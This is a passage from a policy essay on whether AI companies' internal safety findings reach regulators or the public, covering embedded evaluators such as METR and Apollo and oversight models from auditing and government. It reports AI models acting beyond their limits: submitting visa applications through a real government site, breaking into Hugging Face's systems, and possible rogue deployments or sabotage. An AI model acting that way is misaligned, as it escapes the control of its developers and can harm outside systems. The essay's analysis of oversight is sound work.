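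At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

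The board committee is the only recipient the Accord names for an auditor's findings, so they do not have to go to anyone outside the company. A company could give its auditor a contract that allows publication or a warning to the government, but the Accord does not call for one. The auditor's task is also limited to "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If the company's tests worked properly and detected that the model could attack a water plant, an auditor might reasonably report no problems.

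The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Other federal demands

The White House task force that oversees the Accord has made a broader demand that all AI companies disclose and fix incidents like the one Anthropic reported in October, to which the task force was responding. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this requirement a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

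At a meeting days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. A company that ignored the demand would risk the administration's anger, which may well worry it more than a $1 million fine. But nobody could say in advance what the company had to report or by when.

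In October, though, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and security published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices include a useful definition of a "control incident". As Hoefer explains, one occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The practices also define near misses and create channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies.

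This is much broader than the states' definitions and would cover the visa applications. Like OpenAI's misalignment rules, it still would not cover the water-plant result, because the testers had told the model to attack.

Hoefer also sees a problem with getting companies to report candidly. A good incident report records what failed and when engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The task force may have been responding to this problem in November when, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents over the next 12 months. Emergent is a software vendor, so its news page is weak evidence of a policy change. Limiting liability is sensible because companies would lose less by reporting, but the limit would have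 to exclude companies that report late or leave things out.

The government may also learn about a dangerous ability by testing a model itself. Aletihad's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that under a June 2026 executive order, developers can let the government examine their strongest models during the 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that participation is voluntary and that the government cannot block a release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) discusses another voluntary framework for government review, which leading companies agreed to in August. Government testers might discover the water-plant attack on their own, and then the company's silence would matter less. But a company with an alarming result could decide not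 to offer the model for testing.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill, so it does not yet require anyone to report anything. If it became law, licensed verification organisations would check AI companies. Its effect on closed loops would depend largely on whether a verifier had to send a serious finding to its licensing body or only to the company that hired it.

### Three versions of the water-plant finding

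The table shows how these rules apply to the original finding and two variations. In one, the company keeps the model for internal use. In the other, the model attacks a real water plant without being told to while doing unrelated work, and staff stop it before it does harm.

| | Company releases the model on Friday | Company keeps the model for internal use | Model attacks a real plant but does no harm |
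| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Public summary by release day | Confidential summary to the state, usually within three months | Probably no report, unless the model also deceived its developer |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Much as in California, with an annual audit from 2028 | Confidential summary to the state, from 2028 | Much as in California |
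| EU, if the company signed the Code | Model Report to the AI Office, around release day | Probably nothing | Disputed |
| White House Accord | Nothing outside the company | Nothing outside the company | Nothing under the Accord; the task force demands a report but has named no penalty |

The rules more reliably require companies to report on a model at release than to report a real attack that staff stopped in time. They also do little to reveal when a company overrides its own safety team. No American rule in the table requires the company to tell an outsider that the team wanted another month. The EU's Code comes closest, because a Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision. An AI Office official who read the report carefully might learn that the company had gone against an outside evaluator's advice, but could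 still miss an objection that came only from the company's own staff.

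## Can outside evaluators working inside a company carry findings out?

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting them during 2026. Such an evaluator could hear about a staff objection that never reaches a regulator. For example, she could read the safety team's memo about the water plant, ask the team why it wanted another month, and find out how the safety officer replied. How much she can tell anyone else depends on agreements that the companies entered voluntarily, and the terms changed several times that year.

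### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Those models were still in internal testing, well before outsiders would normally have seen them.

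Evaluators on site can also compare a company's official account with what its staff tell them. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to mention things in casual conversation that they would not put in a document, including worries they have not raised with management. Embedded evaluators could therefore learn about an override even if nobody wrote it down. That possibility may make a company reluctant to let them in, and staff who know evaluators are listening may move their more sensitive discussions elsewhere.

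### How the terms changed in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but not one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

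No company had the right to approve the report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public being told. Suppose ten companies join a pilot like this one and the three with the worst results leave. The public would read about seven companies and couldn't tell the three that left from companies that never joined, which is how companies with bad evidence hide in Dye's model. If the evaluator could name the three, readers would know which companies to question. Even the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, which lets a company block publication of the findings but not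 disclosure that a review took place, would be better than a silent exit.

METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected such decisions, though an evaluator also has good reason to leave out a claim it can't defend.

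In the Hugging Face investigation that came next, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits after early drafts of their report exposed gaps. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

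OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except an agreed description of the scope and terms of their work, so the public might have learned little more than that an investigation had happened. But the published report also covered the methods, the evidence, the limits on access and the significance of the redactions, partly because OpenAI did not fully use its right to redact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine".

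Anthropic's older terms were even stricter because they let the company veto publication. They governed a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Updates* dates that review to 20 October.

By then Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it said that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

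Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can look at this material and tell the public what it implies about the risks.

How well this works depends on how much the company redacts. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed allowing redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is the broadest of these grounds, because almost anything an evaluator measures about how an AI company builds its models would interest a competitor.

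OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Two of the four have described their assignments in some detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

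Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo some training records, for example, Apollo could presumably tell readers not to take its silence about those records as reassurance.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access at OpenAI, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

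The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Could the company stop publication? | What could it redact? | Could evaluators mention the redactions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with four companies | No, but it could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, though METR did so only for highly relevant ones |
| Anthropic's older terms | Yes | In effect, anything | Only in a review that Anthropic allowed |
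| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Not the description of scope and terms | Any other non-public information | Yes |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information | Apollo can explain the limits of its work |

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

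The fullest test of these terms so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly six person-months of labour. METR staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

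METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to report this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

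That is a fair reason. Ding's model of AI companies racing each other suggests that even a vague warning can make a rival speed up, and a detailed account of how Anthropic does its research would presumably help a rival more.

But the redactions make it hard for a reader to check the conclusion. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On this index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

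METR's staff had more evidence, but the extra evidence was ambiguous too. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that not all of them agreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That may be the most important claim in the assessment, but outsiders have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

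Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should avoid this situation by publishing their evidence, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the company. If they publish only a verdict, nobody outside can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies will be tempted to hire the friendly one. Cotra conceded that redactions would make perfect outside scrutiny impossible.

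An evaluator can partly solve this by reading the unredacted material and telling the public whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) did this in March for an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR read the original and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to trust Anthropic's account of its own redactions.

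Legislators may be able to see more than the public. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report. Mowshowitz accepts that METR had to allow redactions to get access, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

### What Anthropic had written in August

On the same day, METR published a shorter review of Anthropic's August risk report. This review shows more clearly what an embedded evaluator can add. METR read both the public and private versions of the report.

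Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version of the report as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

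The public sentence was accurate as far as anyone knew, because 1.97 is less than 2, so a law against false statements would not apply to it. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed that point. Only someone with both versions could notice the difference, and METR could describe it only because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, allowed it to. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but it could decide differently next time.

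In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also gives its own view of the risk. It agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

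METR published its original review next to a later version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can see both the objection and what the company did about it. Jesse Moore needed roughly the same thing before the Challenger launch, but he heard only the contractor's final answer.

These examples show that unfavourable findings can get out, but not what share of them do. A veto leaves no public trace if the company uses it before anyone announces a review. The published reviews could be all that METR wrote, or only those Anthropic was willing to release. The October terms are better because they let the company redact a review but not veto it, so the public can read at least part of it.

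Placing outside evaluators inside a company does little to reduce delay. METR published its view on the early warning threshold sixteen weeks after 15 July. If an embedded evaluator learned about the water-plant memo on a Tuesday and the company planned to release the model that Friday, a report published months later would come too late to affect the release.

### Whom a worried evaluator could tell

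For urgent cases, Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements: no formal procedure, escalation to a senior employee, escalation to an oversight body, and escalation to a government body. They describe the last three as steps an evaluator could take in turn.

Without a formal procedure, the evaluator reports to the company, which responds however it normally would. This requires the least of the company, so it makes voluntary participation easier, and it can work. During METR's first embedded project at Anthropic, in March, the company fixed one serious problem less than 24 hours after METR pointed it out. But METR's public account describes no process for handling a refusal. Without one, an evaluator has no agreed way to take a rejected finding to anyone more senior.

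One option is to require the evaluator to give her findings to **a named senior employee** responsible for safety, who must review them and oversee the response. This takes few resources, fits how companies already work, and stops the team under review from dealing with the problem informally. The named person may still have reasons to play down a damaging finding, or may lack the authority to act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for this role, but that officer and the chief executive decide together whether to release a model. If the two had already overruled the safety team about the water plant, the evaluator would be reporting the finding to one of the people who had dismissed it.

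If the company responds inadequately to a finding, the evaluator can take it to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Their members can give a second opinion and may be able to overrule management. This works only if they are independent enough and can compel action. This step suits evaluators who work at the company continuously, because one who visits for three weeks may never learn that the company failed to fix the problem.

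For the gravest cases, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency, which might have the power to investigate or to require a fix even if the company disputes the finding. As long as the agency kept the report confidential, the company could not object that it would help rivals or attackers. But companies would face more legal and reputational risk, and may therefore refuse to host evaluators at all.

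Charnock and colleagues favour combining the three steps, but for now they recommend escalating only as far as the board, and they would add escalation to government as embedded assessments mature. A company that adopted their starting package would run its oversight loop better, but the escalation route for urgent findings would still end inside the company. The public would learn of findings only through the detailed reports they want evaluators to publish every quarter.

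A demanding rule could backfire while assessments are voluntary. A company that hosts evaluators already takes risks that its competitors can avoid by not hosting them. For example, a federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Records that an evaluator makes inside an AI company could likewise reach outsiders through a lawsuit, against the wishes of both the company and the evaluator. If a duty to tell the government were added, the most secretive companies would be the first to refuse evaluators access.

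This argument applies only while companies can refuse to host evaluators. If a law required every frontier company to host them, a company could not escape the duty to report by withdrawing. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028, but an audit of whether a company follows its own rules covers much less than an embedded evaluator does.

A bigger gap is the lack of criteria for moving up a step. Charnock and colleagues call the choice of criteria "an important design question, but one we do not examine here". They give examples of what might justify going to the government, such as a possible violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The water-plant finding might meet neither. The company broke no law by running the test, and whether the threat is imminent depends on how soon someone misuses the model, which the safety team and the safety officer disagree about.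 Without an agreed criterion, the evaluator has to decide whether the case is serious enough, knowing that her organisation could lose its access if she is wrong.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, giving METR as an example and comparing the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do this job because it is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

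On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

METR is more financially independent. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This difference matters because an experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more honestly when the firms they inspected did not choose and pay them.

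Even so, a company can reward an unpaid evaluator with access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Yet METR wrote in its pilot report that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". METR needs access from frontier companies to study their models, and its staff know this when they decide how strongly to oppose a redaction.

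I think METR's November assessment is weak evidence of its independence, even though the timing was awkward for Anthropic. METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it showed the company moving twice as fast as before while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. But investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving faster, and Amodei had already said publicly that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's criticism of the February report and its comparison of the two August versions are stronger evidence, because in both cases METR told readers that Anthropic's own account was inadequate.

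The complaint about staff was fair in September but may become less so. Two and a half people studied one question for eleven weeks, and a company with thousands of employees generates far more questions. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic. Its *Updates* page also reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to hire. Money will probably limit it less than the shortage of people who understand frontier models well enough and have no close ties to anyone who builds them.

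METR has promised less than Amodei did. It wrote that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and the public. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet "verify" AI companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators produce evidence that others can use.

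Gyges is therefore right that METR cannot check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, and METR does not seem to disagree. But an evaluator can carry a finding out of a company without having any authority over that company. She needs to learn of the finding, be willing to report it, and have a right to report it that the company cannot withdraw when it matters. METR's access now gives it a good chance of learning about serious findings, and its record suggests it is usually willing to publish them. Its right to publish is the weakest of the three conditions because it rests on an agreement Anthropic made voluntarily.

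Having several evaluators would help, because a company would find it harder to discourage all of them from reporting the same finding. OpenAI has four but has given them different assignments. If Apollo discovers something during training that the others can't access, only Apollo can report it.

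## How do other fields stop a decider from burying a finding?

METR can publish what it learns at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it. Company auditors, government inspectors and accident investigators have firmer rights, because the people they watch cannot cancel the rules that govern this oversight. Five such rules differ in how much they require of a decider. The mildest only ensure that an outsider hears about a problem. Others require the decider to explain an override in writing or answer a warning in public, and one blocks new spending until a meeting has taken place.

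### Auditors and the one-day deadline

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells the auditor what to do about signs that the company has broken the law. The U.S. Code sets out these steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it would affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
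2. The auditor sees what the company does about it. It must report its conclusions to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.
3. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
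4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign, but it still has to send the report.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the board by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. A board that stays silent delays the report by only one day, and then has to explain why the SEC heard from the auditor instead. The auditor must report even after resigning, which matters because an auditor who has fallen out with a client may prefer to leave quietly.

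Congress also barred private lawsuits against auditors over what they write in these reports, and it let the SEC fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. The SEC treats the reports as confidential investigative records, so an auditor can send one without causing investors to sell the company's shares.

Companies and auditors hardly ever send these reports. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted six by December 1999 in *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) and 29 by May 2003 in its update, *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). The SEC's *Supporting Statement* on Rule 10A-1 (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total, in a country with thousands of listed companies. The number is so low that the SEC let the rule's paperwork approval expire in 2021. Fewer than ten reports a year do not legally count as a collection of information, according to the SEC's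 *Submission for OMB Review* (2025).

People disagree about what the low count means. The accountants' professional body told the GAO that companies usually fix a problem once the auditor raises it, so no report is necessary. The SEC now attributes the low number to the high threshold for reporting, and says the rule gives auditors extra leverage to make management correct illegal acts. In 2000, SEC officials suggested that some auditors simply decide a report isn't required, which the accountants disputed. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the figures, called them "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

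The number of reports alone cannot show who is right. Suppose auditors discover 200 serious illegal acts a year and report five of them to the SEC. If companies promptly fixed the other 195, the rule is working well. If companies fixed only 100 and auditors kept quiet about the remaining 95, it is failing badly.

Cases that the SEC found by other means are more informative. By the end of 1999, it had identified seven in which an auditor might have owed a report but had not sent one. It cleared four and was still pursuing three. If all three turned out to be violations, auditors had reported in six of the nine cases that required a report. That is a respectable share, but it excludes any cases the SEC never noticed.

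According to the GAO update, the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in a year, and nearly 140 of them (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Auditors and boards were then submitting about seven Section 10A reports a year. In many of those 140 cases, the auditor was probably fooled or the reporting threshold was not met, but the SEC was clearly learning about most accounting problems in other ways.

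Most of the reports the SEC did receive were worth reading. Of the 29 companies named in them by May 2003, the SEC had acted against eight and was investigating ten. It closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem. A safety team would be doing well if its findings held up that often, but the rate also suggests that the reporting threshold is too high, since a rule that produces so few false alarms is probably missing real dangers.

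The SEC was firm at first with auditors who failed to report. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions, and five auditors had accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Later enforcement is less clear. When the accounting blogger Francine (2012) asked for more recent numbers, the SEC refused, saying the reports were investigative records. It did say that it could find no record of any action against an auditor for failing to report between January 2007 and September 2011. A failed search is weak evidence that there were no actions, but those years include the financial crisis, when auditors should have had plenty to report.

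The rule's main weakness is that the auditor decides whether its conditions are met, and the company being audited pays the auditor. An auditor who would rather not report can conclude that the company's response was adequate. The conditions are also narrow because they cover only illegal acts. An auditor who discovered that a legal product was likely to kill people would not have to report it to the SEC under this section.

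### The seven-day letter

An inspector general works inside a US government agency, auditing its work and investigating wrongdoing. Federal law creates 70 such posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). A rule for urgent problems covers all but two of them.

Under that rule, also in the U.S. Code, an inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" must report them to the agency head immediately. The agency head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the relevant committees of Congress. She can attach comments but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, cannot alter the report.

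This duty is broader than the auditor's, because a problem can be serious or flagrant without being illegal. It also addresses the complaint that monitors don't know everything the decider knows. An agency head who thinks the inspector general has missed something can explain it to Congress in her comments, and the committee can read both accounts.

One of these letters went to Andrew Wheeler, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), on 29 October 2019. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *"Seven Day Letter" to Administrator Wheeler* (2019) reported that Wheeler's own chief of staff had refused to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. Without the rule, Wheeler could have treated the dispute as a private staffing matter. The letter became public on 6 November, eight days after it was sent.

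Inspectors general rarely send such letters, and there seems to be no regular official count. As with the auditors' reports, the threat of a letter may have some effect even when none is sent, because an agency head who knows that Congress will hear within a week has a reason to settle the problem first.

The weakness is that the letter goes through the person it may embarrass. The U.S. Code requires an inspector general to send routine recommendations directly to the congressional committees and post them online within three days. For the most urgent problems, Congress instead routed the report through that person and relied on a deadline to ensure it was forwarded.

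Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. The president appoints half of them and agency heads appoint the other half, and whoever appoints them can usually remove them. For most posts, whoever removes an inspector general must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in September but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

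### The Ukraine complaint

In 2019 a decider used his place in the reporting chain to hold back a complaint made under a related procedure, which covers "urgent concerns" about intelligence work. Under that procedure, an employee takes a complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence agencies, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress with any comments.

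On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about a phone call between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. The officer alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The administration was also withholding nearly $400 million of military aid to Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and passed it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director, on 26 August.

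Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint, but he did not. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern". In their view, the term covered intelligence activities under the director's authority, and a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not one, so the seven-day deadline did not apply.

The lawyers' reading was arguable, and Maguire later told Congress that he thought both the complainant and Atkinson had acted in good faith. But the executive branch had decided for itself whether a complaint about the president had to be reported to Congress. Dozens of inspectors general signed a letter protesting that the opinion would discourage people from coming forward.

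Atkinson could not send the complaint himself. On 9 September he wrote to the House intelligence committee to say that a complaint existed, that he considered it urgent and credible, and that Maguire had not passed it on. He did not reveal what was in it. He had some legal support for this, because the law also requires the inspector general to tell the committees about any dispute with the director that the two cannot resolve.

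Events then moved quickly:

- On 13 September the committee's chairman issued a subpoena for the complaint.
- On 18 September the Washington Post reported that it concerned a promise Trump had made to a foreign leader.
- On 24 September the House opened an impeachment inquiry.
- On 25 September the administration released a record of the call and let members of Congress read the complaint.
- On 26 September the committee published the complaint, 45 days after the officer had filed it.

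The House impeached Trump in December and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

A notice without contents was enough because, as in Dye's model, the committee could no longer mistake silence for having nothing to report. The committee had no reason to ask Maguire for anything before 9 September, but after that each day he refused looked like evidence that the complaint was serious.

The notice's effect outside Congress is harder to judge. The administration released the aid on 11 September, two days after Atkinson's letter. But the White House had known about the complaint for weeks, and three House committees had announced their own investigation into Ukraine on the same day as the letter, so we can't attribute the release to the letter alone.

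The notice also depended on a recipient with subpoena power, press interest, and a House majority that wanted to pursue the president. A committee controlled by the president's party might have taken no action. Atkinson lost his job for sending the notice. Trump removed him the following April, saying he no longer had full confidence in him.

### Ministers who must overrule in writing

In the British government, the most senior civil servant in each department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. Ministers decide policy, so a minister and an accounting officer can disagree about whether a plan is a sensible use of public funds. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, has a procedure for these disagreements.

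The accounting officer checks significant plans against four standards, which the Institute for Government, a think tank, lists as regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Regularity means that the spending has legal and parliamentary authority, and propriety means that it meets Parliament's standards of conduct. If a plan falls short, the officer raises this with the minister. To go ahead anyway, the minister must give a formal written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The officer then carries out the plan, but the minister bears responsibility for it.

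The department sends the papers to the National Audit Office, which tells Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, according to the Institute for Government (2021). Since 2011 the government has also published directions unless they need to stay confidential, according to its *Ministerial Directions* collection. The procedure has no deadline in days. Instead, the officer should not spend the money until the direction arrives, though the public may wait months to read the direction.

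In 2015, the top official at the Cabinet Office advised against a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity that helped vulnerable children but had a poor record of managing its finances. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in August, days after the money arrived. The rule did not prevent the loss of the £3 million, but it let people find out who had given the warning and who had overruled it without relying on a leak.

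Overruling the official can also be reasonable. In 2020 the head of the state-owned British Business Bank warned that a scheme of quick loans to small firms would attract a lot of fraud. Ministers directed him to launch it because the pandemic was driving firms out of business. Fraudsters did take a lot of money. Ministers could still defend the decision, and the exchange of letters shows that they knew the risk when they made it.

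Directions are rare in normal years. Treasury figures in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, total 26 between 1990 and July 2000, and no year had more than five. The early figures are probably too low, because until December 1994 departments did not have to tell the Treasury about directions that concerned only value for money, according to Hansard (1999).

The Institute for Government counted 55 ministerial directions from 1990 to early 2015, only five of them after the general election of May 2010. The rate fell from about two and a half a year to about one, and the government published none between 2011 and 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions were about supporting businesses through the pandemic.

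The fall after 2010 roughly coincides with the start of routine publication. Perhaps ministers dropped bad plans once they knew that the public would read the official's objection. Or perhaps officials stopped objecting because a request for a direction had become a public attack on their own minister. (A new government that was cutting spending may also have had fewer extravagant plans to object to.)

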